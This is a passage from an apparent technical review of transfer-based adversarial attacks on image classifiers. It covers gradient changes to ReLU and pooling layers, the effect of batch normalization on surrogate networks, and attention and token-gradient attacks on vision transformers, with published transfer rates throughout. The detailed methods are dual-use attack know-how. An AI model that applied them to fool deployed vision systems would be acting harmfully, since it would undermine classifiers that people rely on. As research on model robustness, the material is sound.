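and it scales down the residual modules, which reduces the influence of later layers. An automated search chooses $\beta$ and the scale. The derivative of Softplus is the sigmoid of $\beta z$, so $\beta$ sets how much of the ReLU's blocking remains. For the two-unit example, $\beta = 10$ gives a gradient of about $(0.73, 0.54)$ and $\beta = 1$ gives $(0.52, 0.95)$. As $\beta$ grows, the gradient approaches the ReLU's $(1, 0)$. As it shrinks towards zero, the gradient approaches $(0.5, 1)$, which has the same direction as LinBP's.

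Softplus also changes the forward pass. At an input of zero it outputs $0.69/\beta$ instead of 0, and these offsets build up from layer to layer in a network trained with ReLU. The surrogate's loss becomes smoother, which favours transfer under the lower bound, but its predictions may be worse. The bound can't explain why LinBP and BPA succeed, because both leave the surrogate's loss, and hence its smoothness, unchanged.

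Xu, Gu and colleagues (2023) compared IAA with SGM in *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability*. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 76.34% of the time with IAA and 53.16% with SGM. For examples made on DenseNet-201, the rates were 88.26% and 62.34%. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to Softplus, since IAA also shrinks the residual modules, much as SGM does.

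Xu and colleagues' own attack, PAS, makes the ReLU's contribution adjustable. It relies on the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z),$$

which lets the attacker keep the ReLU's output while sending more or less of the gradient through the linear term $z$. PAS does something similar for convolutions and skip connections, then searches for the combination of weights that transfers best to a VGG-19. It beat IAA on every target except one for which both were near 100%, and from ResNet-152 it fooled ViT-B/16 50.26% of the time, compared with 15.28% for MI-FGSM. PAS uses a second network to choose its settings, an advantage that the other attacks don't have. Its gains also come from several components at once.

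### CNN targets and transformer targets

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, LinBP, IAA and BPA all build on MI-FGSM and use the same ResNet-50 surrogate, ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives their transfer rates in percent.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Visformer | Swin | PiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 22.5 | 14.5 |
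| LinBP | 87.7 | 47.5 | 44.0 | 37.2 | 22.7 | 18.9 |
| IAA | 81.7 | 55.2 | 41.9 | 40.7 | 30.1 | 19.5 |
| BPA | 96.9 | 84.9 | 75.1 | 65.3 | 50.2 | 41.4 |

LinBP adds almost 30 points on VGG-16, about 4 on ViT and practically nothing on PiT. It adds nearly 18 on Visformer, which begins with convolutions. If all networks trained on the same images shared one linear function, ignoring the ReLUs should also help against ViT. The direction LinBP recovers seems to be shared mainly by CNNs and networks with convolutional parts.

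BPA nearly triples the rate on ViT, perhaps partly because of its change to max-pooling. ResNet-50's only max-pooling layer is in the stem, where ordinary backpropagation sends each window's gradient to a single position and leaves gaps between them. BPA's softmax weights fill the gaps, which would make the perturbation smoother. In Wang, Tong and He's tests with momentum, the pooling change alone raised transfer to the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 from 9.00% to 14.70%, compared with 10.94% for the ReLU change alone. Testing each change separately against transformers would show whether the pooling change also helps more there.

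IAA does much worse here than in Xu and colleagues' comparison. It averages 48.1% over the benchmark's thirteen targets, only 1.6 points above SGM. The surrogate is different, and IAA's searched settings may not carry over to it. DRA pursues the same aim by fine-tuning the surrogate and does far better on ViT, so the Softplus substitution probably achieves only a small part of what is possible.

Strong transfer does not require any of these changes to the activation gradient, since OPS uses none of them and averages well above BPA's 66.5% over the thirteen targets.

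### Surrogates trained with different activation functions

An attack that alters the gradient of a ReLU network doesn't show how a network trained with another activation function would behave, since training would give it different weights. Few controlled studies compare surrogates trained with ReLU, GELU or SiLU. Hwang and colleagues' regression can't isolate the effect of GELU because GELU occurs mostly in transformers. Guo and colleagues retrained VGG-19 without its late ReLUs, but they didn't replace them with another activation function.

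Kurakin and colleagues set up a closer test in 2016. They trained two Inception-v3 networks with ReLU from different initial weights and a third with ELU, which resembles ReLU but levels off smoothly at −1 for negative inputs. The ELU network reached 78.0% accuracy, about the same as the ReLU version. Transfer between the two ReLU networks is the baseline for judging transfer to and from the ELU network. However, they trained only one ELU network, and Katzir and Elovici found that initial weights alone can change transfer, so each activation function would need several training runs.

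Researchers have studied activation functions more closely in adversarial training, where they measure the network's own robustness. Early work on ImageNet found that smooth functions helped. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found a less clear pattern on CIFAR-10, where SiLU raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points, or by 1.13 with extra unlabelled images, but the ranking of the other functions changed between the two settings. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven functions, including GELU, SiLU and Softplus, in otherwise identical ResNet-18 networks, and ReLU performed best. Adversarially trained networks are strong surrogates, so a more robust activation function might also improve transfer, but differences of about a point are much smaller than the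 effect of adversarial training itself.

If the truncation argument is right, a network trained with GELU should be a stronger surrogate than one trained with ReLU, because it already passes most of the gradient that BPA restores in a ReLU network. The derivative of GELU at the two hidden inputs in the example is about 0.58 and 0.42, which gives a gradient of $(0.58, 0.84)$, very close to BPA's. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, adversarial examples made on DeiT-B, which uses GELU, transferred to CNNs slightly less well than those made on VGG-19, which uses ReLU. DeiT's heavy augmentation and its attention layers could hide an advantage from GELU, so the comparison doesn't refute the prediction. Training the same ResNet-50 several times with each activation function under one recipe would test it.

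## Batch normalization

Most CNNs place a batch normalization layer between each convolution and its activation function. Two studies compared the same architectures with and without these layers and found that the versions without them were stronger surrogates. Showing that normalization itself causes the difference is harder, because it also changes a network's training and accuracy.

### What the layer computes

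During training, the layer takes one channel's outputs $h_1, \dots, h_B$ for a batch of $B$ images and computes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i h_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i (h_i - \mu)^2, \qquad \tilde h_i = \gamma\,\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta.$$

The small constant $c$ prevents division by zero, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the batch, so an image's output depends on the other images in it. At test time, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are constants.

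Write $s$ for the fixed value of $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}$, and suppose the convolution before the layer computes $w \cdot x + b$. Then

$$\gamma\,\frac{w \cdot x + b - \mu}{s} + \beta = \Big(\frac{\gamma}{s}\,w\Big) \cdot x + \text{constant}.$$

At test time, batch normalization only rescales the weights of the preceding convolution and shifts its output. A VGG-16 without batch normalization could therefore compute the same function as one with it, given the right weights. Any effect on transfer must come from the weights that training finds, so batch normalization is more like a training method than a part of the network under attack.

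### Two routes to weaker transfer

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) argue in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* that batch-normalized networks rely more on fragile features, which small perturbations can change. Attacks on such a network would transfer less well because they disturb features that other networks use less.

Batch normalization could amplify faint patterns. In a small example, two uncorrelated pixels each have variance 1. One channel computes $2p_1 + p_2$, a much fainter one computes $0.1p_1 - 0.3p_2$, and the network adds the two. The gradient is $(2.1, 0.7)$, so FGSM pushes both pixels in the same direction. With $\gamma = 1$, batch normalization divides the channels by their standard deviations, 2.24 and 0.32. The gradient becomes $(1.21, -0.50)$, so FGSM pushes the pixels in opposite directions. Training could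 undo this by making $\gamma$ small for the faint channel, but it will not if the faint pattern helps to predict the label.

The second route is through the size and curvature of the gradient. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, cite an earlier analysis in which gradients grow exponentially with depth in normalized networks. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that sensitivity to the input can grow exponentially with depth even when no layer's weights stretch their input. They use two nearly identical batches, one of which has linearly dependent columns. Each layer rotates a batch and rescales its columns to length one, and over many layers this turns the small difference between the batches into a large one. The rescaling depends on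 the whole batch, as it does in training, so the proof doesn't directly cover a network that normalizes with fixed statistics.

A larger gradient can make a target easier to fool, but it can't by itself weaken a surrogate, because FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign. For a surrogate, curvature matters more. Benz and colleagues measure it by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient after adding slight random noise $\nu$:

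$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_x J(x) \cdot \nabla_x J(x+\nu)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x) \rVert\,\lVert \nabla_x J(x+\nu) \rVert}\right].$$

A score near 1 means that the gradient's direction is stable. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had a lower score with batch normalization throughout training. The results of one-step and iterated attacks are also consistent with greater curvature. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 with batch normalization kept 51.3% accuracy under one-step FGSM at a budget of 4/255, compared with 23.3% without it. Under iterated PGD at 1/255, the normalized network was less accurate, at 56.1% compared with 63.2%.

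Benz and colleagues treat the stability score as a measure of how much a network relies on robust rather than fragile features. The score measures curvature just as directly, so a difference in scores could come from either the features or the curvature.

### VGG-11 as the surrogate

Galloway and colleagues tested transfer between pretrained VGG networks on 2,048 ImageNet images. They crafted untargeted examples on VGG-11, with and without batch normalization, using ten steps of I-FGSM. The table gives each target's remaining accuracy in percent, so lower values mean stronger transfer.

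| Surrogate | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-13 with BN | VGG-16 with BN | VGG-19 with BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 53.8 |
| VGG-11 with BN | 58.2 | 61.6 | 64.4 | 45.0 | 54.1 | 58.7 |
| Difference | 20.4 | 17.8 | 16.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

The unnormalized surrogate is stronger against all six targets, by 16.5 to 20.4 points on unnormalized targets and 2.1 to 4.9 points on normalized ones. Galloway and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to the match between a normalized surrogate and a normalized target, but the normalized surrogate is still weaker against all three normalized targets. Each comparison uses the same target for both surrogates, so the target's mistakes on clean images largely cancel out.

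Matching the target's normalization still helps a surrogate. Suppose the unnormalized surrogate has a general advantage of $a$ points and matching adds $m$ points. The average gaps then give $a + m = 18.2$ for unnormalized targets and $a - m = 3.8$ for normalized ones, so $a$ is about 11 and $m$ about 7. Normalized networks seem to share some weaknesses that unnormalized networks lack.

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) found that perturbations made with DenseNet and ResNet surrogates transferred better to VGG networks with batch normalization than to those without, and concluded that normalization makes a network more vulnerable. However, DenseNets and ResNets normally use batch normalization too, and in Galloway and colleagues' test, normalized targets were easier to fool than unnormalized ones only when the surrogate was also normalized. The better transfer may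 therefore be due to the surrogate and target both using batch normalization.

The experiment covers one surrogate depth and quite small perturbations. On images scaled to unit variance, ten steps of 0.005 change a pixel by at most about 3 on the 0 to 255 scale.

### Removing normalization from VGG-19 and ResNet-50

Benz and colleagues ran four attacks on ImageNet from VGG-19 and ResNet-50 surrogates. The table gives the average transfer rate, in percent, to five other CNNs. It excludes the target with the surrogate's own architecture, which the paper's averages include.

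| Surrogate | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | DIM | TIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 with BN | 41.6 | 55.4 | 56.8 | 52.1 |
| VGG-19 without BN | 57.8 | 68.0 | 66.3 | 63.2 |
| ResNet-50 with BN | 69.1 | 79.4 | 89.4 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 without BN | 88.7 | 90.9 | 96.4 | 90.1 |

Removing normalization improves transfer from both surrogates under every attack. For ResNet-50, the gain is largest against Inception-v3, where I-FGSM's success rate rises from 34.2% to 72.1%. ResNet-50's overall gain is smaller with a better attack, falling from 19.6 points for I-FGSM to 7.0 for DIM, partly because several of DIM's success rates are already close to 100%.

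These results fit the conflicting reports about VGG networks, since Wu and colleagues found VGG surrogates with batch normalization weak, while Su and colleagues found those without it strong. But I-FGSM attacks still transfer better from a ResNet-50 with normalization than from a VGG-19 without it, averaging 68.5% and 55.9% respectively on the four targets the two surrogates share. The lack of normalization can therefore explain only part of VGG's reputation as a strong surrogate.

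### Is normalization the cause?

Normalized networks are usually more accurate, and accuracy can itself affect transfer. In Benz and colleagues' experiments, normalization raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.4% to 74.2% for VGG-19 and from 71.6% to 76.5% for ResNet-50. Miller and Vosoughi had found that most surrogates transfer best before training ends, and Benz and colleagues saw the same pattern in ResNet-18. An unnormalized network learns more slowly, so it may resemble a normalized one whose training stopped early.

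Learning rate is another possible confound, because batch normalization lets a network train at higher rates. Galloway and colleagues compared VGG-8 networks with and without batch normalization on CIFAR-10 at the same rate, then gave the normalized version a rate ten times higher and trained both for longer. The gap in accuracy under white-box PGD hardly changed, going from 17 points to 15. Benz and colleagues found that learning rate, weight decay and the choice of optimizer had little effect on the stability of the gradient. Neither group measured transfer at different learning rates. The pretrained VGG networks came without training details, which Galloway and colleagues took as a sign that the effect is general, but this also means the two versions may have been trained differently.

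The most direct evidence for fragile features comes from altered training sets. Benz and colleagues used an attack on a ResNet-50 to change each image slightly towards a random class, then labelled the image with that class, so that only fragile features predicted the label. A ResNet-18 with batch normalization began to learn after about 25 passes through the data, while one without it never did better than guessing. In a second training set, robust features indicated one class and fragile features another. The normalized network learned the robust features first and then largely stopped using them, while the unnormalized one relied on them throughout.

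This supports the claim that normalization helps a network learn fragile features, but it is weaker evidence about transfer. The fragile features came from a ResNet-50, which presumably had batch normalization, so an unnormalized network might have learned a different kind. A surrogate that relies on fragile features also need not be weak, since an attack on features that many networks share should transfer well. The matching effect in the VGG-11 experiment suggests that normalized networks share some fragile features.

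Adversarial training discourages fragile features without removing the normalization layers, so it helps test whether the layers themselves limit transfer. Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s with batch normalization reached 97.2% and 94.8% with I-FGSM on the same five targets, compared with 88.7% for the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 without batch normalization. Batch normalization therefore doesn't prevent a network from being an excellent surrogate, and its effect on transfer seems to depend mainly on how ordinary training uses it.

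### Other normalization layers

Layer, group and instance normalization also rescale activations. Instance normalization uses the mean and variance of a single channel within one image. Benz and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with each of these methods and with batch normalization, and measured its accuracy on clean images and under white-box PGD.

In a separate test, images were altered without a perturbation budget until one VGG-16 represented them like pictures of another class. The test, in effect one of targeted transfer, measured how often versions with other normalization layers assigned the images to that class. The last column averages the results over the four other versions. All figures are percentages.

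| Normalization in VGG-16 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Transfer to the other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 34.0 | 73.5 |
| Batch | 93.7 | 28.6 | 52.5 |
| Layer | 92.5 | 28.9 | 56.3 |
| Group | 92.8 | 26.7 | 56.4 |
| Instance | 90.7 | 13.4 | 36.6 |

Every kind of normalization lowers both robustness and transfer. Accuracy can't explain this, because the network with instance normalization is less accurate than the unnormalized one yet transfers half as well. The cause is also unlikely to be specific to batches, since layer, group and instance normalization never mix information between images. The main limitation is that the altered images could differ greatly from the originals, unlike ordinary adversarial examples.

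Hwang and colleagues' clusters fit this similarity between layers, since a ResNet-50 with group normalization joined the batch-normalized ResNets. A normalizer-free ResNet-50 fell in a different cluster, but networks there typically use 256-pixel images and leaky ReLU, a ReLU variant that passes some negative values, and either could explain the difference. A normalizer-free RegNet stayed in the same cluster as an ordinary RegNet, and two other normalizer-free networks joined a third cluster with ConvMixer and PoolFormer. Lacking normalization therefore does not seem enough by itself to group networks together. The score is symmetric, so it also can't show whether any of these networks became a stronger source of transfer attacks.

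Normalizer-free networks would allow a better test of source strength. Early versions replaced normalization with careful initialization and were less accurate, but later ones that standardize the weights are as accurate as batch-normalized ResNets (*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, 2022). Comparing these later networks with batch-normalized ResNets as surrogates would remove the accuracy gap. Benz and colleagues left that comparison to future work.

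Recent research offers little evidence on how batch normalization affects adversarial transfer. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) found that batch, group, instance and layer normalization all increased memorization in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with partly corrupted labels. Networks that memorize more might have gradients more specific to their own training, but the study did not measure transfer.

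There is even less evidence on layer normalization in vision transformers. The 2026 memorization study also trained ViTs with and without it, again without testing transfer. The ViT attacks that *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) describes change attention maps, token embeddings or the gradients of attention and MLP blocks, but not layer normalization. Results for batch normalization may not apply to layer normalization, because layer normalization computes its divisor from each image and so remains active during the attack. Zhang and colleagues found that ViTs trained with sharpness-aware minimization were much stronger surrogates than standard ViTs, despite lower accuracy, so training can change a ViT's strength as a surrogate even with layer normalization.

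### Changing the surrogate's statistics

An attacker can also alter normalization inside a finished surrogate. Liang and Xiao (2023), in *StyLess*, insert an instance normalization layer after one of the first blocks of a CNN. The layer replaces each channel's mean $\mu(z)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ with new values:

$$z' = \sigma'\,\frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} + \mu'.$$

Liang and Xiao's attack alters the surrogate by mixing the image's own statistics with those of another image, then rescaling the result by random factors between 0 and 2. At every step, the attack adds the gradients of ten altered surrogates to that of the original. It discards alterations that make the surrogate predict a wrong label.

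With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, StyLess raised I-FGSM's transfer to Inception-v3 from 46.2% to 68.3% and MI-FGSM's from 59.2% to 78.9%. Transfer for a combination of momentum, resizing and blurring rose from 90.2% to 98.4%. Changing only the means barely helped, while changing only the scales added about 5 points. Judging by the formula, this is probably because a new mean adds a constant, whereas a new scale changes how much gradient each channel passes back, which is the quantity that batch normalization fixes during training.

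StyLess computes eleven gradients per step while the plain attack computes one, so averaging over varied surrogates may account for much of the gain. Masking in MLP-Mixer also varies the surrogate and raises transfer without involving normalization. A comparison with ten copies altered in some other way would help separate the effect of averaging from that of normalization.

Other attacks vary such statistics while training a network to generate perturbations. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) randomizes the mean and standard deviation used to normalize the input image, so that the perturbations also work on models trained on other kinds of pictures. *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mixes batch normalization statistics from several datasets to attack systems that match photographs of the same person. The method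 also uses two other techniques, and the task differs from ImageNet classification, so its overall gain is weak evidence of how normalization affects transfer between classifiers.

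## Attention and token gradients in vision transformer surrogates

Attacks such as BPA alter ReLU and max-pooling layers, which a standard vision transformer doesn't have. Its gradient flows through attention weights and token vectors, and since 2021 researchers have built attacks that change that flow. They usually explain the improved transfer by arguing that part of this gradient is specific to the surrogate. A simpler explanation is that many of these attacks also add randomness or smooth the gradient, and both improve transfer from CNN surrogates too.

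### The gradient's routes through one block

A transformer block takes a table of tokens $Z$, with one row per token, and computes

$$\hat Z = Z + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(Z)), \qquad Z' = \hat Z + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat Z)).$$

Inside the attention layer, each head computes attention weights $A$ and values $V$ from the same tokens and outputs $AV$. Both factors depend on the image, so by the product rule a small change to the image changes the output in two ways:

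$$d(AV) = A\,(dV) + (dA)\,V.$$

In the first term the content of the tokens changes while the mixing weights stay fixed. In the second the mixing weights change. Write $D_V$ and $D_A$ for the corresponding parts of the derivative and $D_M$ for the derivative of the MLP. The derivative of the whole block is then

$$(1 + D_M)(1 + D_V + D_A) = 1 + D_V + D_A + D_M + D_M D_V + D_M D_A,$$

which gives the gradient six routes through each block. A ViT-B has 12 blocks and so $6^{12}$, or about 2.2 billion, routes. Only $4^{12}$ of them, less than 1%, avoid the attention weights in every block, although the count doesn't show how much gradient each route carries.

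Attention weights can mislead an attacker. For example, a token might attend to two others with weights $a$ and $1-a$. The first has a value of 2, which rises at rate 1 with some pixel, while the second's value stays at −1. Increasing that pixel also lowers the first token's attention score at rate 1. The output's derivative with respect to the pixel is then $a - 3a(1-a)$, where the first term comes from the values and the second from the attention weights.

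| Network | $a$ | Through the values | Through the attention weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Target 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.27 | 0.63 |
| Target 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.03 | 0.96 |

The surrogate and the two targets have identical values and differ only in attention. An attacker who follows the surrogate's full gradient to raise the output lowers the pixel, which is the wrong direction for both targets. If the attacker drops the attention term from the gradient, they raise the pixel, which works on both targets but fails on the surrogate when the step is small. Dropping the term would hurt the attack on a target whose attention matched the surrogate's.

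The attacks below change different parts of this map.

| Attack | Attention weights | Values | MLP | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ensembling | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Connects the loss directly to every block |
| Pay No Attention with PatchOut | Gradient cut | Unchanged | Unchanged | Perturbs random patches at each step |
| Token Gradient Regularization | Gradient scaled down, extremes removed | Same | Same | None |
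| Forward Propagation Refinement | Randomized in a few blocks | Averages the attention layer's output over steps | Averages the output over steps | None |
| Redundancy method | Randomly reset or swapped between heads | Unchanged | Randomly thinned | Adds tokens |

### Connecting the loss to every block

Naseer and colleagues start from the fact that a ViT's class token has the same length after every block, so the attacker can pass any block's class token to the network's final classifier. With blocks $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and a final classifier $g$, this gives $n$ classifiers,

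$$F_k(x) = g\big(f_k(\cdots f_1(x))\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, n.$$

The attack raises the joint loss of the blocks' classifiers, so an early block receives gradient directly from its own classifier as well as through all the later blocks.

The early classifiers are poor at first. In DeiT models, accuracy after each of the first six blocks is almost zero, because training fitted the classifier only to the last class token. The researchers therefore add a token refinement module after every block:

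1. The module arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid.
2. A convolutional residual block processes the grid, and averaging reduces the result to one vector.
3. A linear layer adjusts the class token.
4. The module adds the two vectors and passes the sum to the classifier.

The attacker trains these modules for one pass through the ImageNet training images and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The table gives transfer rates in percent at a perturbation budget of 16.

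| Surrogate and attack | Target | Plain attack | Self-ensemble | Self-ensemble with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T, MI-FGSM | ResNet-152 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 54.0 |
| DeiT-B, MI-FGSM | ResNet-152 | 44.7 | 54.3 | 70.2 |
| DeiT-B, MI-FGSM | ViT-L | 57.5 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| DeiT-B, DIM | ResNet-152 | 59.1 | 78.4 | 84.9 |
| DeiT-B, DIM | ViT-L | 61.4 | 79.1 | 78.9 |

Under the plain attack, the larger DeiT-B is a slightly weaker surrogate than DeiT-T, but with both additions it is 16 points stronger against ResNet-152. The weak transfer from larger transformers therefore depends partly on the attack, and comparisons that use plain attacks can understate how much a large transformer shares with other networks.

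Refinement may help against CNNs partly because it adds a convolution to the surrogate. Added to DIM and the self-ensemble, it raises the rate by 5.5 to 7.1 points on the four CNN targets but changes it by about a point or less on four of the five transformers. The refined surrogate is in effect a hybrid, so its gain on CNNs may not reflect the features of the original transformer alone.

### Cutting the gradient through the attention weights

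In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduce the Pay No Attention attack (PNA), which removes the gradient through the attention weights $A$. The attack computes the predictions normally but treats $A$ as a constant in the backward pass, so that $d(AV)$ becomes $A\,(dV)$. It needs no training and no extra gradient computations.

To test the idea, they divided the 12 blocks of ViT-B/16 into three groups of four and ran I-FGSM with the attention gradient on or off in each group, for eight combinations. Transfer fell as the attack used more of the attention gradient, from 42.47% with the gradient off everywhere to 29.92% with it on everywhere.

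They combined PNA with two other changes. PatchOut applies the perturbation $\delta$ to a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step, and an extra term in the loss rewards a larger total change:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J\big(f(x + M \odot \delta), y\big) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $M$ is 1 on the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere. The ablation used ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, 2,000 images, ten steps and a budget of 16. The table gives average transfer rates in percent.

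| Added to I-FGSM | Transformers | CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.97 | 10.63 | 5.50 |
| PatchOut | 34.92 | 12.55 | 7.07 |
| Reward for a larger change | 37.79 | 16.55 | 10.00 |
| PNA | 42.47 | 18.75 | 10.97 |
| PatchOut and the reward | 48.82 | 24.55 | 14.67 |
| All three | 59.15 | 36.23 | 23.87 |

The unmodified attack scores about 3 points lower here than in the experiment with groups of blocks, and the paper doesn't explain why. PNA is the most useful single change, and it adds 10 to 12 points on transformers and CNNs even when the other two are already in place. But the reward for a larger perturbation isn't specific to transformers, and on its own it raises the score about 70% as much as PNA does.

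MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM, fooled CNNs 35.63% of the time from the same surrogate, almost as often as I-FGSM with all three changes. Adding the three changes to MI-FGSM raised the rate to 48.79%.

Wei and colleagues suggest that PNA works because it weakens interactions between patches, which earlier work had linked to poor transfer. Their own comparison gives this explanation little support. IR, an attack that reduces these interactions directly, averaged 27.1% on their eight transformer targets, compared with 26.2% for I-FGSM.

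### Regularizing token gradients

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, keep every route open but limit what passes through it. They argue that a few tokens with extreme gradients dominate the attack's direction and that these tokens tend to reflect features specific to the surrogate. Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) works during the backward pass:

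1. The attack reads the gradient at three places in each block: the attention map, the layer that computes queries, keys and values (QKV), and the MLP.
2. It multiplies the gradient by 0.25 at the attention map and the MLP, and by 0.75 at the QKV layer.
3. In each channel, it finds the tokens with the largest and the smallest gradient and sets both entries to zero. An entry of the attention map belongs to a pair of tokens, so there the attack clears the entry's whole row and column.
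4. It passes the altered gradient back to the earlier layers.

If four tokens have gradients of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one channel, setting the largest and smallest to zero reduces the variance from 0.097 to 0.017. Multiplying the gradients by 0.25 then divides the variance by 16.

The second reduction is only a matter of scale. Average gradient variance in ViT-B/16 fell from 38.7 under MI-FGSM to 4.4 under TGR, but this drop doesn't show that the gradient's direction improved. Scaling can change the direction only by giving the skip connections a larger share of the gradient, much as SGM does. Removing extreme tokens helps separately from scaling, since transfer rose when one was removed at each end instead of none, though it fell when more than three were removed at each end.

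The next table compares parts of TGR with other attacks on the same ViT-B/16 surrogate. All of them use momentum. VMI is VMI-FGSM, which wasn't designed for transformers. The published ablation averages count the surrogate among the transformer targets, so the table's averages exclude it, assuming a 100% success rate on it.

| Attack | Seven other transformers | Four CNNs | Three adversarially trained CNNs |
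|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.9 | 29.0 | 19.5 |
| TGR on the MLP only | 51.2 | 30.0 | 19.9 |
| TGR on the QKV layer only | 59.0 | 33.7 | 23.1 |
| TGR on the attention map only | 62.7 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| PNA | 62.8 | 38.8 | 26.3 |
| VMI | 62.4 | 41.3 | 29.0 |
| TGR on all three | 69.8 | 42.7 | 29.3 |

Most of TGR's gain comes from the attention map, but there it does no better than PNA, which discards the attention gradient altogether. TGR's advantage over PNA must therefore come from its changes to the rest of the block. VMI matches PNA on transformers and comes close to full TGR on CNNs, so TGR improves on VMI mainly against other transformers.

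TGR also improves transfer from a network that has no tokens. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues applied it to the feature maps of a 152-layer ResNet, transfer to Inception-ResNet-v2 rose from 50.8% to 67.6%, while VMI reached 58.6%.

Later methods refine the same idea. Gradient Normalization Scaling (GNS) identifies mild gradients, then normalizes and scales them. Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT) adjusts the scaling from layer to layer and drops some patches.

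### Changing the forward pass

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* alters the network's activations and leaves the backward rule alone. The attack, FPR, has two parts. Attention Map Diversification (AMD) replaces the attention weights $A$ in a few chosen blocks with

$$A' = \mathrm{softmax}(A \odot M),$$

where each entry of $M$ is a random number between $1-d$ and $1+d$. For ViT-B, $d$ is 25 and AMD applies to five of the 12 blocks.

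This change makes a row of attention weights nearly uniform unless one weight in it was large. ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, so the weights in a row average about 0.005, and multiplying them by numbers between −24 and 26 usually leaves them close to zero before the extra softmax. In a nearly uniform row, that softmax also multiplies the gradient through the attention weights by at most $26/197$, or about 0.13. AMD therefore does part of what PNA does, as a side effect of randomizing the attention.

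The other part, Momentum Token Embedding (MTE), adds past values to the outputs $E_t$ of every attention layer and MLP at step $t$:

$$\hat E_t = \eta\,\hat E_{t-1} + s\,E_t,$$

with $\eta = 0.3$ and $s = 0.8$ for ViT-B. This steadies the activations from one step to the next, as momentum steadies the gradient.

In the ablation with a ViT-B surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled six CNNs 50.2% of the time and six transformers 51.6%. AMD raised these rates to 78.4% and 82.1%, MTE to 79.6% and 78.4%, and the two together to 83.8% and 84.7%. Dropping attention maps at random in the same five blocks gave only 58.9% and 55.8%.

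The results depend heavily on which blocks AMD changes. Full FPR with randomly chosen blocks reached 70.7% transfer on CNNs and 67.7% on transformers. Applying AMD alone to all 12 blocks gave 47.0% and 34.1%, lower than the plain attack. The recommended procedure starts with regularly spaced blocks and swaps in neighbouring ones until transfer improves, which risks fitting the choice to the test targets.

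Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, make more varied changes. Earlier work had shown that a ViT can lose some of its tokens or attention heads with little loss of accuracy. They use this spare capacity to vary the surrogate during the attack, with five operations:

- setting random attention scores to zero before the softmax, which gives those tokens a neutral score without excluding them;
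- swapping attention maps between heads while the values stay in place;
- adding some tokens from the unaltered image at each block;
- replacing the MLP with the average of several randomly thinned copies;
- appending learned tokens that make the surrogate harder to attack.

The attack keeps a table of probabilities with one row per block and one column per operation. At each step it samples operations for every block, then adjusts the probabilities to favour choices that gave a higher loss.

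Liu and colleagues tested each operation separately. The attack's success rate on the surrogate stayed high until about 40% of the attention scores were reset, and transfer to each target rose and then fell as that share increased. The learned tokens had the clearest effect. MI-FGSM had an average success rate of 54.1% over eight networks, including the surrogate. The average rose to 68.3% with 400 tokens learned separately for each image and to 69.8% with 400 tokens shared by all images. With a shared set of only 10 to 50 tokens, the average fell to between 22% and 27%. The gains came with about twice as many extra tokens as the image has patches, which adds computation to every step.

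### The methods in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues run these attacks on a ViT surrogate with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps, but they give no MI-FGSM rate for that surrogate. The closest substitute comes from Liu and colleagues, who used the same eight undefended architectures, budget and number of steps. They also tested PGN, which seeks flat regions of the loss and isn't specific to transformers. The table gives transfer rates in percent.

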